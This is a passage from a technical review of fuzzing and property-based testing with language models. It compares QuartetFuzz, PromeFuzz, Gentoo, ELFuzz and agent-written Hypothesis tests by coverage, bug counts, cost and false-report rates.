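They first used the checks on harnesses written by people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked 586 harnesses from 70 OSS-Fuzz projects against the first two principles and found violations in 53. Maintainers have confirmed 45 of these and fixed 35. Fourteen of the harnesses had been causing false crashes. Others had barely tested their target, and repairing one in the image library OpenCV made it cover almost 11 times as much code in a 60-second run.

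A harness that uses a library incorrectly can hide bugs as well as cause false crashes. One OpenSSL harness called functions in the wrong order. After the order was corrected, it exposed a bug that had existed for more than 25 years, in which the code for DES, an old encryption method, read outside a buffer.

### Comparison with human-written harnesses

Sheng and colleagues also built a harness generator, QuartetFuzz. One agent chooses which functions to fuzz. A second reads headers, tests and existing callers, and records how to use each function, citing a source line for each claim. A third writes the harness, looks for possible mistakes in it, creates inputs that should expose them, and uses a debugger to check whether those inputs reach the target.

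One evaluation compared QuartetFuzz with OSS-Fuzz-Gen, PromeFuzz and human-written harnesses on 100 functions. PromeFuzz is an academic system from 2025 that collects a library's documentation, types and call sequences before it writes a harness. All three systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each harness ran ten times for ten minutes, with no starting inputs. A harness that failed to build or covered no code counted as zero in the averages. The last row of the table leaves out those failures.

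| | Human | QuartetFuzz | PromeFuzz | OSS-Fuzz-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working harnesses | 100 | 96 | 74 | 64 |
| Average line coverage | 17.7% | 17.7% | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| Average branch coverage | 17.6% | 17.5% | 13.4% | 9.2% |
| Cost per harness | – | $1.65 | $1.98 | $2.43 |
| Line coverage, working harnesses only | 17.7% | 18.4% | 16.9% | 16.9% |

On average, QuartetFuzz's line coverage was close to that of the human harnesses, and for 72 of the 100 functions it was within two percentage points. The last row suggests that the three systems differ mainly in how often they produce a working harness, and much less in how much code a working harness covers. This comparison is rough because each system failed on different functions, which may have been harder than average.

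The experiment's design limits what we can conclude from the generated harnesses matching human ones. The harnesses ran for ten minutes without starting inputs, which is very different from years of fuzzing with a large corpus, and a human harness may depend on such a corpus. The researchers also told every system which function to test, and they modified PromeFuzz and OSS-Fuzz-Gen to accept the same instructions. PromeFuzz normally writes harnesses for groups of functions, so testing one function at a time may have put it at a disadvantage. Finally, the experiment measured coverage, which is an imperfect predictor of bug finding.

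A separate deployment on 23 projects gives evidence about bugs. QuartetFuzz wrote 115 harnesses, which led to 81 crashes. It attributed 44 of them to its own harnesses and repaired those, and the researchers reported the other 37 to the projects. They then reran 14 harnesses that had found nothing, this time with starting inputs from a separate generator, and found five more bugs. The harness code was the same in both runs, so a correct harness may still need better inputs. (The next section discusses generators that language models write.)

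Of these 42 reports, maintainers had fixed or confirmed 29, rejected 2 and not yet answered 11. Sheng and colleagues give a false-report rate of 4.8%, which counts all 11 unanswered reports as real bugs. Among the 31 answered reports, the rate is 6.5%. Both rates are far lower than HarnessAgent's 43 false reports out of 58, but QuartetFuzz had already removed 44 crashes itself. Without that step, more than half of its crashes would have been false. Like FalseCrashReducer, this filter may also remove real bugs. Sheng and colleagues report that a similar filter in PromeFuzz raises the share of real bugs among its crashes from 2.7% to 89.7%. Without the filter, a reviewer would examine about 37 crashes for every real bug.

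### Why compiling and adding coverage isn't enough

The acceptance tests that Yang and colleagues describe can favour a harness that breaks a function's contract. Such a harness may add coverage by executing error-handling code that valid inputs can't reach. The agent assigned to raise coverage made the suggestion that broke one of FalseCrashReducer's rules.

The requirement to run for a minute without crashing can cause the opposite mistake. It is meant to catch misuse, but it also rejects a harness that finds a real bug within seconds. The model then has to revise the harness, and the easiest change is often to avoid the input that crashed. In the `GetRoot` example, the model might add a line that skips buffers shorter than three bytes. If the missing check in `GetRoot` is a real bug for some callers, the revised harness will pass all the tests and never find it.

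A better test is to run the harness and check what happens. A debugger can confirm that an input reaches the library's own function. When Sheng and colleagues removed this check and the other self-attacks from QuartetFuzz, the number of working harnesses fell from 96 to 84. All 12 lost harnesses compiled and ran but didn't reach their targets. Clear instructions alone were less effective. When the researchers gave five models the four principles as a checklist, the best result was 79 working harnesses.

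Reaching the function doesn't show that the harness can find bugs in it. A tester could plant a bug that valid calls trigger and see whether the fuzzer finds it. For example, the tester could make `delete` lose the right subtree whenever it removes a key with two subtrees, and add an assertion that checks the remaining keys if the harness lacks one. The harness that deletes only the smallest key would still miss this bug, because the smallest key never has a left subtree. Running the correct version as well would show whether the harness causes false crashes. This takes more work than measuring coverage, and the result depends on which bugs the tester plants.

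### What people still decide

A model can gather evidence about how a function's callers behave, but someone responsible for the library has to decide what the library guarantees to callers that behave differently. Sheng and colleagues recognise this in their audit by not applying the principles about public functions and suitable targets to human-written harnesses, because a project's own developers may have good reasons to test an internal function directly. A maintainer may also want `GetRoot` to handle a one-byte buffer safely even if no current caller would pass one.

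Maintainers also decide whether to accept model-written harnesses. When Sheng and colleagues contacted 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about them, 58% never answered, 24% were receptive and 10% refused. The main concern was false reports, which earlier automated tools had produced in large numbers. In October 2026, Google's reward programme for its open-source software stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), Google attributed the change to a sharp rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of them invalid. Those reports didn't necessarily come from fuzzing, but maintainers have to examine false crashes in much the same way.

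People also have to say what the program should do besides not crash. Amusuo and colleagues counted only crashes, and note that fuzzing researchers generally leave it to a program's owners to write assertions for other expected behavior. The `is_valid` check that exposes the duplicate-key bug is one such assertion.

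## Input generators written by language models

Besides writing harnesses, language models can supply the test inputs. A model can write each input itself, write a generator that then runs without the model, or write the properties and the generators together.

### Cost and distribution

When a model writes the inputs itself, every test costs money. If one input costs a tenth of a cent, a million cost $1,000. It therefore makes sense to request a few inputs from the model and generate the rest with a fuzzer. *SDLLMFuzz* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a model to write files that AFL++ then mutates.

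Writing a generator with a language model is a one-time cost. In *Fuzzing with Agents?*, Vikram and Padhye report an average of $7.54 per generator for the cheapest of their three agents. On ChocoPy, a compiler for a typed subset of Python, this agent's generators ran about 104 inputs per second, or 1.1 million in a three-hour run. The generator therefore costs about $7 per million inputs, excluding machine time, and less per input in a longer run.

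An agent that writes the properties as well as the input generators can cost about as much. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cost of $5.87 per Python module. But the same model then chooses both the inputs and the oracle.

Inputs that a model writes directly also have a different distribution from those produced by a generator it writes. The model can include cases that random draws almost never reach, such as the lowest 32-bit integer, but a tester has no code from which to work out how likely it is to write any particular input. A model-written generator is ordinary code, so a tester can label its outputs, tune its weights or, as Ng and colleagues did with Claude's help, prove facts about it. However, the generator never produces a kind of input that the model left out when writing it.

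### How Gentoo writes a generator

Vikram and Padhye's system, Gentoo, gives a coding agent a terminal, the source code of a Java library and an hour to write a generator for it. The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.5 and works roughly as follows:

1. Read the source code and write a generator for JQF, the framework that includes Zest.
2. Fuzz the library with this generator for two minutes.
3. Read a report on the important conditions in the library's code, which gives the number of saved inputs that took each branch.
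4. Change the generator so that it produces more inputs for the neglected branches, and return to step 2.

To choose the important conditions, one version, Gentoo-S, scores each branch by the number of code blocks that the program can reach only through that branch. If a branch leads through three such blocks before rejoining the main path, its score is three, because the program can also reach the code after the join by another route.

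In ChocoPy, one condition tests whether the two sides of a `+` have the same type. The branch for equal types controls 10 blocks, and the other, which handles two lists with different element types, controls 40. After one fuzzing session, 822 saved inputs had reached the condition, but only 24 had taken the second branch. To take it, a program has to contain something like `[1, 2] + ["hello"]`, which a general-purpose generator will rarely produce. The agent can see from the report exactly what to add.

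The fuzzer saves inputs that cover something new, so unusual inputs are probably more common among saved inputs than among all inputs. The 24 in 822 is therefore not the generator's probability of reaching that branch.

The score also doesn't reflect how hard a branch is to reach. In Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, the highest-scoring conditions were in the code that splits text into symbols, and over 10,000 inputs had already taken all of their branches. A second version, Gentoo-L, has the model choose the conditions by reading the source. For Rhino, it chose conditions in the parser, which only well-structured programs can reach. A third version, Gentoo-Base, has no report on conditions and uses the fuzzer's usual statistics and the saved inputs.

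### Results on seven libraries

Vikram and Padhye ran each of the three versions five times on each of seven libraries, and 101 of the 105 attempts produced a generator that compiled. They then fuzzed with each generator for three hours and compared its branch coverage with that of a human-written generator from earlier research.

On six of the seven libraries, the best Gentoo version covered 2% to 148% more branches than the human-written generator. The difference was significant on four: the JavaScript compiler Closure, the JSON library Gson, the compression library Commons Compress, and Rhino. The comparison favours Gentoo somewhat because it uses the best of three versions for each library.

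The lead depends heavily on the human-written generator. The 148% lead was for Commons Compress, where the human-written generator produced purely random bytes, while Gentoo's generators wrote the header, checksums and coding tables that a compressed file needs. For Rhino, Gentoo-S covered 31% more branches, partly because its generators used rare JavaScript features that the agent had found in the source code.

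For ChocoPy, the lead was only 2%. The human-written generator records the classes it has declared and picks one as the parent of each new class, so inheritance is common in its programs. Gentoo's generators use a fixed set of class names and produce inheritance only in their more complex programs.

All three versions of Gentoo covered 54% fewer branches than the human-written generator on BCEL, a library that reads compiled Java files. The human-written generator builds its files with BCEL's own construction functions. Gentoo's agents had the source code of these functions, but their generators wrote the files byte by byte, and BCEL often rejected the results early. Their generators ran more than six times as many inputs per second as the human-written one, but this didn't make up for the lost coverage.

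The reports on conditions seem to have mattered less than the first draft. Coverage rose after the first draft in 74% of the runs that used reports, with a median gain of about 12%. But Gentoo-Base reached similar coverage without reports and cost about 40% less. The reports can also be misleading. In three of five runs on Closure, they showed that no input had reached the highest-scoring condition, so Gentoo-S simplified its programs to make more of them compile, and coverage fell.

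### Is coverage guidance still necessary?

Vikram and Padhye also ran every generator in two ways, once with random choices and once with Zest's coverage guidance:

| Generator | Average gain in coverage from guidance | Libraries with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 40% | 7 of 7 |
| Gentoo-Base | −0.1% | 0 of 7 |
| Gentoo-S | 0.8% | 0 of 7 |
| Gentoo-L | 2.0% | 0 of 7 |

They conclude that guidance is largely unnecessary with a generator that encodes enough knowledge of the library. On Commons Compress, guidance raised coverage by 229% when the fuzzer started from random bytes, because the fuzzer could discover the file format step by step. But it has much less to discover when the generator already writes the format correctly.

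Guidance can be useless either because the generator is very good or because it is too narrow, so the result doesn't show that these generators reach everything worth reaching. Zest mutates the choices inside a generator, so it can only produce inputs that the generator could already produce. On BCEL, Gentoo's generators covered less than half as many branches as the human-written one, and guidance still brought no significant gain.

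One of the ChocoPy generators illustrates the second possibility. The methods it generates always return a fixed value, such as 7 or `True`, which guarantees that the types match. If the compiler had a bug that appeared only when a method returned a sum, *p* would be 0 under this generator, with or without guidance.

The experiment could also have missed small gains. Each of the five runs of a Gentoo version used a different generator, which adds noise. The human-written generator was the same in all five runs, so a small gain was easier to detect. On ChocoPy, its 3% gain was significant.

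Vikram and Padhye measured coverage, not bugs, so guidance might still help find bugs in code that both methods cover. They tested seven libraries, mostly for well-known formats, and Claude may have seen the libraries' source code in training. Zest's mutations can be very destructive because of the havoc effect, so a fuzzer that makes smaller changes might have gained more from guidance. For a tester with a model-written generator and limited time, the results are a good reason to try random choices first, but not to rule out guidance.

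### ELFuzz

*ELFUZZ* (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025) describes another system, which improves generators by selection. Starting from a Python program that outputs random text, the system runs for 50 rounds. In each round, a language model makes 200 variants of the current generators by rewriting a few lines, cutting a generator off and continuing it differently, or joining the start of one to the end of another. ELFuzz runs 1,000 inputs from each variant, records which code they execute, and keeps ten generators for the next round.

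ELFuzz keeps the ten generators that cover the most code together, which can differ from the ten with the highest individual coverage. Suppose it could keep only two of three generators, which cover lines 1–10, lines 1–9 and lines 11–15. The first two have the highest individual coverage, but together they cover only 10 lines. ELFuzz would keep the first and third, which together cover 15. When Chen and colleagues selected by individual coverage instead, the final generators covered 6.6% to 62.5% less.

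The model was CodeLlama-13B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Writing a generator took from about 20 hours to two and a half days, depending on the program. Each generator then ran for ten minutes, and AFL++ used its outputs as the starting corpus for 24 hours of fuzzing.

To measure bug finding, Chen and colleagues used a tool that undoes past security fixes to plant 2,180 bugs in the XML library libxml2, 1,092 in the Python interpreter and 780 in the database SQLite. AFL++ triggered the most bugs in all three programs when it used ELFuzz's corpus. The largest lead was on SQLite, where it triggered 216.7% more bugs than with the corpus from GLADE, a tool that infers a grammar from example files.

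ELFuzz also found bugs faster, not counting the time it took to write the generator. With ELFuzz's inputs, AFL++ took 30 minutes on SQLite to find three-quarters of ELFuzz's final total. It took 18 hours with inputs from the next best method, a grammar written by experts. But ELFuzz first needed about 41 hours to write its generator, so in a single campaign the grammar would have reached that number first. This comparison leaves out the time the experts spent on the grammar, and a project can reuse either the generator or the grammar.

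Other methods triggered 16 planted bugs that ELFuzz didn't. Six of these needed language features that ELFuzz's generators never produced, such as Python's `match` statement and nested `SELECT` queries in SQLite. A seventh needed UTF-16 text, but ELFuzz writes all its inputs in UTF-8. AFL++ can in principle produce such inputs by mutation, but it didn't in these runs.

In a separate 14-day campaign, 30 copies of AFL++ used ELFuzz's inputs to fuzz cvc5, a solver for logical formulas that can include arithmetic. They found five new bugs, two of which the developers had already fixed in a newer release. Three of the five were vulnerabilities, including one that lets an invalid command read and possibly change memory through an error message. No other method ran for comparison, so the campaign shows that ELFuzz can find real bugs but not that it finds more than other tools.

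### Do Gentoo and ELFuzz conflict?

Gentoo's results suggest that guidance adds little to a good generator, while ELFuzz uses its generated inputs to start a guided fuzzer that runs for a full day. The two studies don't contradict each other, because ELFuzz compared different starting inputs for the same fuzzer and never compared the day of guided fuzzing with a day of running the generator alone.

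The fuzzers also mutate different things. Zest changes a generator's choices, whereas AFL++ changes the finished text and can therefore produce inputs that the generator cannot. This may be useful, because four of the planted bugs that ELFuzz missed involved features that neither its generators nor the experts' grammars explicitly produce. Chen and colleagues think mutation may reach those features by chance. A direct test would run the same model-written generators in three ways (alone, with Zest, and as a source of inputs for AFL++) and count planted bugs instead of branches.

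### Agents that write the whole test

In Maaz and colleagues' study, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 wrote properties as well as generators. It read a Python module, its documentation and the code that calls it, looking for explicit claims about the module's properties. It then wrote Hypothesis tests for those properties and ran them. When a test failed, the agent decided whether the test or the module was wrong, and either corrected the test or wrote a bug report.

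The agent examined 933 modules from 100 packages and wrote 984 reports. Claude scored the reports, and two of the researchers examined a random sample of 50 from the top 80% by score. They judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be bugs worth reporting. At $5.56 per report, each valid bug cost about $10 and each bug worth reporting about $17, not counting the time people spend sorting the reports. The rate for all 984 reports may be lower, since the sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth.

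The two researchers often disagreed before discussing their verdicts (Cohen's kappa was 0.31), and neither maintains the packages. After they improved the scoring, 21 reports received full marks, and 18 of these were valid. A developer who read only the top reports could see a much higher share of valid ones, but might miss bugs further down the list.

Maaz and colleagues reported five bugs to the packages' developers, who accepted patches for three. In the numerical library NumPy, a function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative ones. Another report described a date library whose Easter dates for the Julian calendar did not always fall on a Sunday, as the agent's property required. The library's maintainers said this behaviour was intentional. A later summary, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based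 testing*, says the team is reporting more bugs after extensive manual checks.

### How many bugs the tests miss

The share of valid reports doesn't show how many bugs the agent overlooked. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures missed bugs by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. It uses only bugs that the libraries' own tests miss and that generic random inputs rarely trigger. Models read the documentation and wrote tests with Hypothesis, which usually ran 200 inputs per test.

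The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% of the bugs on average, and the weakest found 42.1%. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%. When prompted only for a failing test, with no mention of property-based testing, Opus 4.8 found 39.3%, because it usually stopped after one bug.

Jing and colleagues examined a sample of the failures in property-based tests and attributed 62% of them to the inputs. In half of these, the generator's range of values didn't include the ones that trigger the bug. In the other half, the test used `assume` to discard exactly the inputs that trigger it. For `insert`, the second mistake could be this line:

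```python
assume(key not in keys(tree))
```

The precondition removes every input that triggers the duplicate-key bug, although it looks sensible because people usually insert new keys.

### When the program and the generator miss the same case

Suppose a model has written the `insert` with the duplicate-key bug, and the same model then writes this generator:

```python
def gen_case():
    new, *old = sample(range(-20, 21), 10)
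    tree = None
    for k in old:
        tree = insert(tree, k)
    return tree, new
```

Python's `sample` draws ten different numbers, so the new key is never in the tree and *p* is 0. The usual measurements don't show this, because all the trees are valid, the tool discards nothing, and the tests soon execute every branch of the faulty `insert`.

A report like Gentoo's wouldn't help either, because the faulty `insert` has no separate branch for equal keys that the report could list as neglected. Coverage feedback can reveal a case that the generator leaves out, but it may miss the case if the program has no code specific to it.

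How often the tests miss the bug depends on how often the two omissions occur together. Suppose a model leaves duplicate keys out of 10% of its generators, regardless of the program. The tests then cannot find the bug in 10% of the programs that have it. If the same misreading of the task causes both omissions, that share could be close to 100%.

None of these four studies measured this directly, which would require a model to write both programs and generators, and someone to count the cases missing from both. PBT-Bench gives indirect evidence, because it shows how far the blind spots of different test writers overlap. Jing and colleagues combined eight models with two prompts, ran each combination three times, and counted a bug as reliably found if at least two of the three runs found it:

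| Tests | Bugs reliably found |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, asked for property-based tests | 86.8% |
| The same, plus Sonnet 4.6 with the open-ended prompt | 95.1% |
| All 16 combinations | 99.5% |

So most of the bugs that the best combination missed were hard for only some test writers. The largest improvement came from the same model with a different prompt. That prompt didn't require Hypothesis, and no model used it unless required to, so the tests were hand-picked examples. A different way of testing may matter as much as a different model. But these models were testing code they hadn't written, so their omissions may overlap less than those of a program and a generator with the same author.

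A second model doesn't guarantee independence if both models work from the same flawed information. Liang and colleagues point out that a description generated from buggy code still derives from that code, even if the second model sees only the description. If the first model describes `insert` as adding a new key to a tree, the second may also generate only new keys. Someone who writes the generator from the original requirements, without having seen the program, is less likely to repeat the program's omissions.

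Planted bugs can reveal such gaps in a generator, but not if the tester makes them only by removing cases the program already handles. The faulty `insert` has no equal-key case to remove, so the tester also has to take cases from the requirements.

A simple second generator can help a lot, because it builds in fewer assumptions about which inputs matter. Suppose half the tests keep using `gen_case`, and the other half replace its new key with an independent draw from −20 to 20. The tree holds nine keys, so the replacement key is already in the tree 22% of the time. Over all tests, *p* rises from 0 to 11%, and a run of 100 tests finds the bug more than 99.99% of the time.
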